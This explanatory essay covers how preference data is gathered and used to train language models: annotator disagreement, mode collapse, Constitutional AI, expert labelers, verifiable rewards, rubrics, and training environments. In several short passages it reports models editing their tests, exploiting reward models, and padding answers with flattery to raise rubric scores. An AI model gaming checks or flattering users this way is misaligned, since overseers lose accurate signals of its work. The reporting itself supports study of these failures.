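If two labelers choose different poems, standard training treats one of the choices as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in two datasets that included each annotator's individual answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four judgments each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better reply on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

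The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned each one or more causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One user asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One reply began in a "mumbling pot" and the other in a "kitchen-bramble", and the choice depended on which nonsense a person liked. Annotator mistakes can't explain that kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements reflected individual preferences. But the researchers identified the causes by reading the replies themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately on what the causes were (kappa was about 0.6).

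Suppose 100 people vote on two poems, and 60 choose poem A. Everyone may have a slight preference for A and choose it six times out of ten. Or 60 people may firmly prefer A while 40 firmly prefer B. The votes look identical, and in both cases two people agree 52% of the time. A reward model would also learn the same score gap in both cases, the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

Asking everyone again a week later would separate the two cases, because people with firm tastes would repeat their earlier choice every time, while the waverers would do so only 52% of the time. Developers rarely collect repeat judgments, because each one costs as much as a judgment on a new pair.

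Standard reward models are poor at recognizing when readers disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favored one reply about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when training included every individual vote. They also tested a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, so that a poem half of readers love and half dislike looks different from one everybody finds acceptable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.16 higher than the standard models at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

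### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Some people may have no firm taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Many gave a different answer when asked again months later. Other people form a view only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

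The researchers looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

They found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine view that was still developing. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most PRISM ratings reflected no real preference.

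Ratings also varied with wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful requests, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave a 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These inconsistencies affected the combined ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

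The Bradley–Terry model already allows for wavering. If someone picks poem A three times out of four, a model can learn that they weakly prefer it. The researchers accept this, but want to distinguish weak preferences from ratings that reflect no preference and ratings that depend on irrelevant wording. They would discard empty ratings, rewrite confusing questions, and keep real disagreements as disagreements. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

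Their evidence applies only partly to stories. Both datasets use numerical scores, and the 2019 labelers' scores had drifted in ways that choosing between texts on one screen avoids. Harm ratings also differ from literary taste. A reader may ordinarily choose one poem for its sound one day and another for its argument the next, so a developer who treats either choice as the reader's permanent taste is mistaken.

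### How an average choice becomes the only choice

A labeler compares a few outputs for one prompt and never sees the thousands of other stories the model will write. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after each stage of training. RLHF made them better at handling prompts unlike the training data than imitation alone did, but it also made their outputs less varied.

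Users also noticed this loss of variety, which researchers call mode collapse. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* notes that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that would not write unrhymed poems.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows one way training can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose the starting model writes poems like A and poems like B equally often, and 60% of readers prefer A. The reward gap is 0.41, and training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.41/β). If β is 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching readers' preferences. If β is 0.15, a typical value from the 2019 fiction work, the factor is about 15 and the policy writes A 94% of the time, so the 40% of readers who prefer B get it about once in 16 attempts.

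*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes as a second cause that labelers tend to favor familiar text. This fits findings in psychology, and the paper reports the same bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that people favor replies to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

To see the effect on training, suppose this liking adds α log ρ to an output's score, where ρ is its probability under the starting model. If q is everything else that readers value in the output, the best policy becomes

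π(output) ∝ ρ^(1 + α/β) × exp(q/β)

A starting model might write three equally good openings for a story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.15, the exponent is 3, and training changes the shares to 78%, 17% and 5%, although no reader thinks the first opening is better written. More labelers wouldn't fix this, because they share the preference.

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as simply asking for many answers, or somewhat worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 90% of the possible answers with the simple request and 69% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 79%. Because a change of prompt can bring variety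 back, the model can't have lost it entirely.

Other researchers change how they train models. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good replies among the preferred examples, or reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

Other stages of training besides preference training also affect variety. *Attributing Model Collapse* found that imitation and reward-based training changed different kinds of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models trained by imitation can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, though it acknowledges that preference training has tended to reduce variety.

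Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that when people wrote stories with help from an AI, the individual stories were rated higher but were more alike. A reader who judges one story at a time sees the improvement but not the similarity.

### Whose taste should count?

The argument for using ordinary readers' preferences is that most stories are written for them. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about a bear wants one the child will enjoy, even if a professor would object to the ending. In the 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as closer to the book-buying public than the trained writers are. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. The trained writers may agree with one another partly because their graduate programs taught them similar standards.

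The case against lay preference is that quick choices can reward whatever is easiest to like. Porter and Machery's readers seem to have liked poems less for being difficult. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and says that great characters and plots are none of these things. Training a model on quick choices does little to encourage poems that improve with rereading. Experts can also explain what is wrong with a story, which helps a writer or developer fix it.

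The experiments with poems and passages recorded first impressions, so they can't show whether ordinary readers would change their minds with more time. If people who spent a month with both poems came to prefer the harder one, the experts would be good at predicting what readers want on reflection. If they still preferred the easy one, the experts would just have a different taste.

Knowing that an AI wrote something also changes what people think of it. The general readers in 2025 judged passages without knowing which were AI-written, and Porter and Machery's second experiment suggests that they would have rated the AI-written ones lower if they had known.

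The person who makes a request is the best judge of the result. The case for using lay preference is much weaker when a developer trains one model for everyone on an average of strangers' choices. General readers in 2025 agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so that average describes few of them well. Experts would score more consistently but would still impose one group's taste on everyone else. A developer could instead ask what each reader wants, or train a model to write in several styles and let people choose.

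### Data companies hire poets

By 2023, companies that supply training data were looking for literary expertise. Scale AI advertised for creative writers fluent in English, Japanese or Hindi, according to Quartz, citing the news site Rest of World. The listings offered hourly pay and sought people with graduate degrees or professional experience. Creative writers earned more than ordinary data workers, whom Scale AI paid $13.98 an hour for work in Japanese, according to *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets*.

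Recruits were to write original short stories or poems for models to learn from. According to DailyAI's *Companies are hiring creative writers to train AI models*, Appen, another data company, told Rest of World that creative writers' "unique expertise" helped it produce training data for poetry, song lyrics and narrative writing. The listings did not name the AI developers who would use the work, so outsiders cannot trace its effect on a particular model.

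Screenwriters later took on this work too. In WIRED's *I Work in Hollywood*, one describes taking 20 AI-training jobs in eight months and calls such work "the new waiting tables".

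## What was added to ordinary preference ranking or replaced it, 2022–2026

Hiring poets changed only who made the comparisons. Developers went further when they had language models do the comparing, replaced comparisons with automatic tests, or split one overall verdict into many smaller ones. Most of these methods still relied on people, who spent more time writing down what a good answer should contain and less time picking the better of two.

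### A model picks the less harmful reply

For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, workers provoked the model into harmful replies and picked the worse one in each pair. Their choices did not record the standard they applied. In *Constitutional AI*, published that December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model choose between replies instead. It applied 16 principles written by people, which the researchers called a constitution.

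In the first of two stages, a model trained to be helpful answers provocative prompts. The researchers prompt it to criticize its own answer against one randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they train a base model to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, this new model writes two replies to a provocative prompt. A judge model reads the conversation, one principle and both replies, and chooses A or B as if taking a multiple-choice exam. One principle asks for the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each letter and rescales the two to add up to 1. The reward model then trains on

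loss = −p log σ(rA − rB) − (1 − p) log σ(rB − rA)

where p is the rescaled probability of A. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, so p is 0.75. The loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 points above B, because the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is 1.1. A labeler's single choice sets p to 1 and puts no limit on the gap. One question to the judge therefore yields a graded answer that would otherwise take a poll of many labelers, though the grade reflects the judge's confidence and not how many people would agree.

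When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it became almost certain of nearly every choice. Keeping the probability it assigned to each choice between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

Human evaluators found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human comparisons, and it tended to explain why it objected to a request instead of evading it. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

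Overoptimization remained a problem. With too much training, the assistant answered many provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A model judge can also share the labelers' weaknesses, as GPT-4o did when it preferred math answers that looked helpful but were wrong. If one model judges 100,000 pairs, its biases affect every judgment. People also have to choose the principles, and the judge has to interpret vague terms such as "wise".

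### Physicians and accountants join the labelers

Some errors are visible only to people with the right training, so AI companies began to hire such people. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (September 2024) that a year earlier "we could get away with hiring undergraduates". By the time of the article, Cohere was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants.

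Suppliers recruit these specialists for each project. If a developer wants its model to improve at Swedish history, a company such as Invisible Tech finds people with relevant degrees. Invisible's founder told Reuters that the company had 5,000 specialists in more than 100 countries and that over 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI alone.

Invisible paid up to $40 an hour. Another supplier, Labelbox, paid $15 for basic topics and up to $200 for subjects such as quantum physics. By November 2025, some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors were earning hundreds of dollars an hour for such work, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

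If each comparison takes 10 minutes, as it did for WebGPT, 100,000 comparisons cost $250,000 at $15 an hour and about $3.3 million at $200 an hour.

An expert's comparison still records only which reply was preferred, not why. If a physician rejects a reply because it gives the wrong dose, the comparison used to train the reward model doesn't show whether the dose, the length or the tone decided the choice.

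In The Verge, Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025) calls preference data "a crude signal" because a model can more easily learn to tell users they have made an excellent point than to check facts against reliable sources. The article adds that even when experts judged the answers, the results often just sounded more expert. Models that did well on bar exams invented case law, and models that passed accounting tests picked the wrong cells in a spreadsheet.

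### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the output because an automatic check can score it, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running software tests. This score is called a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model that reasons at length before answering.

DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, from a base model, rewarding it for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The researchers did not use a reward model at this stage because they had found that policies exploit such models during long training, and because retraining the reward model takes extra computation.

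For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and the software compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a math problem and 4 are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the problem contributes nothing to training, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

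R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew longer as it checked its work and tried other approaches. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, because the reward did not depend on readability.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable worked solutions and later brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety, which can't be checked against an answer key. Another DeepSeek model, rather than human labelers, made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because R1 could start to exploit them with longer training.

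An automatic check can also reward the wrong thing. Code can pass its tests and still be ugly or inefficient, and some models have learned to edit the tests. Most writing has no suitable check, which is why developers turned to human comparisons. Professional work has the same problem. Dzieza and Field point out that the quality of a legal brief depends on its audience and purpose. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told them that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and works badly with several conflicting values.

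### Nineteen criteria for one emergency

A rubric replaces the single verdict with a written list of criteria, and a grader checks the output against each one. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models handle medical conversations, contains nearly 50,000 criteria written by physicians. In one conversation, a user asks what to do about an unresponsive neighbor. According to Dzieza and Field, a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and is graded on 16 other criteria.

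Each criterion in HealthBench carries between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. The score is

score = points earned / total of all positive points

with negative scores counted as zero. The table shows how this could work for two replies about the neighbor. The points, the two replies and the last two criteria are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
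|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance at once | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to check for a pulse | 7 | No | Yes |
| Explains when to perform CPR | 9 | No | Yes |
| Says to find a defibrillator | 6 | No | Yes |
| Is calm and reassuring | 3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving the neighbor a drink | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 14% | 91% |

Reply A earns 5 of 35 possible points and reply B earns 32. A labeler without medical training might have chosen A for its reassuring tone, but under the rubric that tone can add only 3 points, and the developer can see which advice is missing.

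HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, but developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI trained a model this way on medical questions. It scored up to 28% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall mark. Scale AI sells training data, including the kind of expert work that rubrics require.

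*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper version in which software writes a checklist from each user's instructions. It was the only method the researchers compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gain was 6 points on the benchmark that measures how many of an instruction's requirements a reply satisfies.

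Rubrics can cover style too. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics and reported a 5.2% gain on open-ended tasks, especially in the humanities. But a policy can exploit a rubric's grader much as it exploits a reward model. The trained models learned to open with a compliment to the user and to praise their own answers, which raised their scores without improving the content. The researchers had to write another rubric to penalize this.

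A rubric also omits whatever its writer didn't think of. If reply B had included a dangerous instruction that no criterion mentioned, its score would still be 91%. Stories are especially hard to cover with a rubric. In 2023, experts applied 14 questions, effectively a rubric, to *New Yorker* stories and agreed only moderately on individual answers.

### Who writes the rubrics

Writing a rubric takes much longer than choosing between two replies. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that they often spend 10 hours or more refining one. According to people in the data industry, AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 people. Investors and industry insiders roughly estimated that AI companies would spend more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, and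 that about five companies would account for most of it.

For *You Could Be Next*, also in The Verge, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers along this supply chain. Some write rubrics, some grade them, and others write a "golden output", the ideal answer to a prompt, or spell out each step of the reasoning that leads to it. Companies may also want prompts that their models can't yet handle, so workers have to find one that makes the model fail before they write the rubric.

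Writing rubrics gets harder as models improve. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had been completing three or four a week. By late 2025 the worker struggled to finish even one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language, and the project ended soon afterward.

Time pressure threatens the quality of expert data, as it did with ordinary labels. A retail specialist writing prompts for the data company Mercor saw the target time per task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and, although data companies forbid using AI, asked chatbots how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. Mercor told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from workers who expected something like a full-time job.

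### Practice in an invented company

A rubric for one answer is a poor test of whether a model can do a job that takes days and involves many documents. For such jobs, developers use training environments, simulated workplaces where a model can act, make mistakes and try again. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes three parts: a "world" of messages, slides and spreadsheets like those in a real company; working copies of common office software; and tasks with a way to check the result. The check can be a software test or a rubric.

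At Mercor, teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers build these worlds by role-playing colleagues at an invented company. They receive email accounts and calendars, then create a hundred or more documents. One worker described spending several 16-hour days writing them. One invented company was a mining firm deciding whether to enter the data-center business. Another team then looked for tasks in this world that the model failed and wrote rubrics for them. The name of one project, Management Consulting World No. 133, suggests there could be hundreds of these worlds.

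Checking only the end result can miss errors a model makes along the way. If a test checks only whether an email arrived, a model can pass even if it also sent the email to the wrong people or deleted a file. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale AI's vice president of engineering, told Dzieza and Field that a good environment needs to check more than one action.

Judging quality is still difficult with environments, because someone has to decide what a good report to the mining company's board would contain. The environments also have to resemble real work closely enough for the skills to carry over. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Dzieza and Field that if AI companies' expectations were right, the need for human data would fall as models improved. But in late 2025 the companies were spending more than ever, often on data for narrow uses.

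### The dispute over "sweatshop data"

Some people in the industry concluded that simple labeling was finished. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued in *Sweatshop data is over* that low-paid contractors had been enough to teach early models the basics, but that newer models needed full-time specialists. A person who spends months designing an environment can build in what an infrastructure engineer knows about security, backups and gradual failure, which a contractor doing short, separate tasks can't do. Besiroglu and colleagues also argued that environments stay useful as models improve, much as a game can challenge players of very different skill.

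In his *Time* article *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) agreed that the big money had moved to expert data but replied that low-paid work had not gone away. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that the number of these workers was not falling: "Quite the opposite." Many of the people who had moderated content or labeled data were now checking whether AI systems worked as intended.

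Edwin Chen, founder of the data company Surge AI, also told Dzieza and Field that AI companies were still buying the older types of data. He said demand for them was "always increasing" and described the old and new types as almost complementary.

Most of the people making these predictions sell what they recommend. Mechanize, the company behind *Sweatshop data is over*, builds training environments, and its essay ends with a job advertisement. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, sells the work of highly paid experts and dismisses Surge and Scale AI as "legacy crowdsourcers" (the article's paraphrase). Surge sells both older and newer types of data, so Chen benefits if customers believe they need both. Miceli has no such product, but her comments cover many kinds of data work and don't show how many people were still comparing chatbot replies.

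Mercor's own projects are better evidence that simple labeling continued. In 2025, about 5,000 of its workers were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November, Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. One worker, a former freelance journalist who had been writing rubrics, was offered a job judging the tone of chatbot conversations and how well the model followed instructions.

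These accounts are consistent with the strongest evidence on both sides. Spending on expert data can grow much faster than spending on simple labels even as more people do simple labeling. The same professional may also do both kinds of work, writing a detailed rubric one month and tagging videos the next.

### Where human comparisons still help

The best argument for still collecting human comparisons is that they can guide automatic labeling on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs. People carefully checked a small share of them, and language models, guided by those verified choices, labeled and filtered the rest. The researchers trained eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the resulting pairs. These models set records on seven standard tests.

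Careful selection of training pairs mattered as well as their number. In an early experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs, or 1.8% of the data then available, outperformed earlier reward models with 70 billion parameters. The result shows that a modest amount of careful human work can still improve a reward model. It doesn't show how much better a policy would write after training against the improved model. The tests also measure only agreement with existing judgments about which answers are better.

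Collecting more human votes may also not remove some of their limits. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI projects, has collected 50,769 votes in which people in the UK and the US preferred one of two models. By June 2026, its accuracy in predicting these choices had stalled at 66%, and demographic differences explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Voters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet Prolific found that a model trained on the combined votes would still learn sycophancy. This matches the earlier finding that a reward model can exaggerate a weak preference.

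OpenAI was also still studying human rankings in January 2026, when Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released CoVal. The dataset combines people's rankings of replies to contested questions with rubrics that state the values behind those rankings. Scores from the rubrics predicted rankings set aside for testing. CoVal is a prototype for studying disagreements about values, so it isn't evidence of how much OpenAI's commercial models depend on rankings. But it addresses an old weakness of preference data by letting a developer who disagrees with the crowd's choice look up the reason for it.
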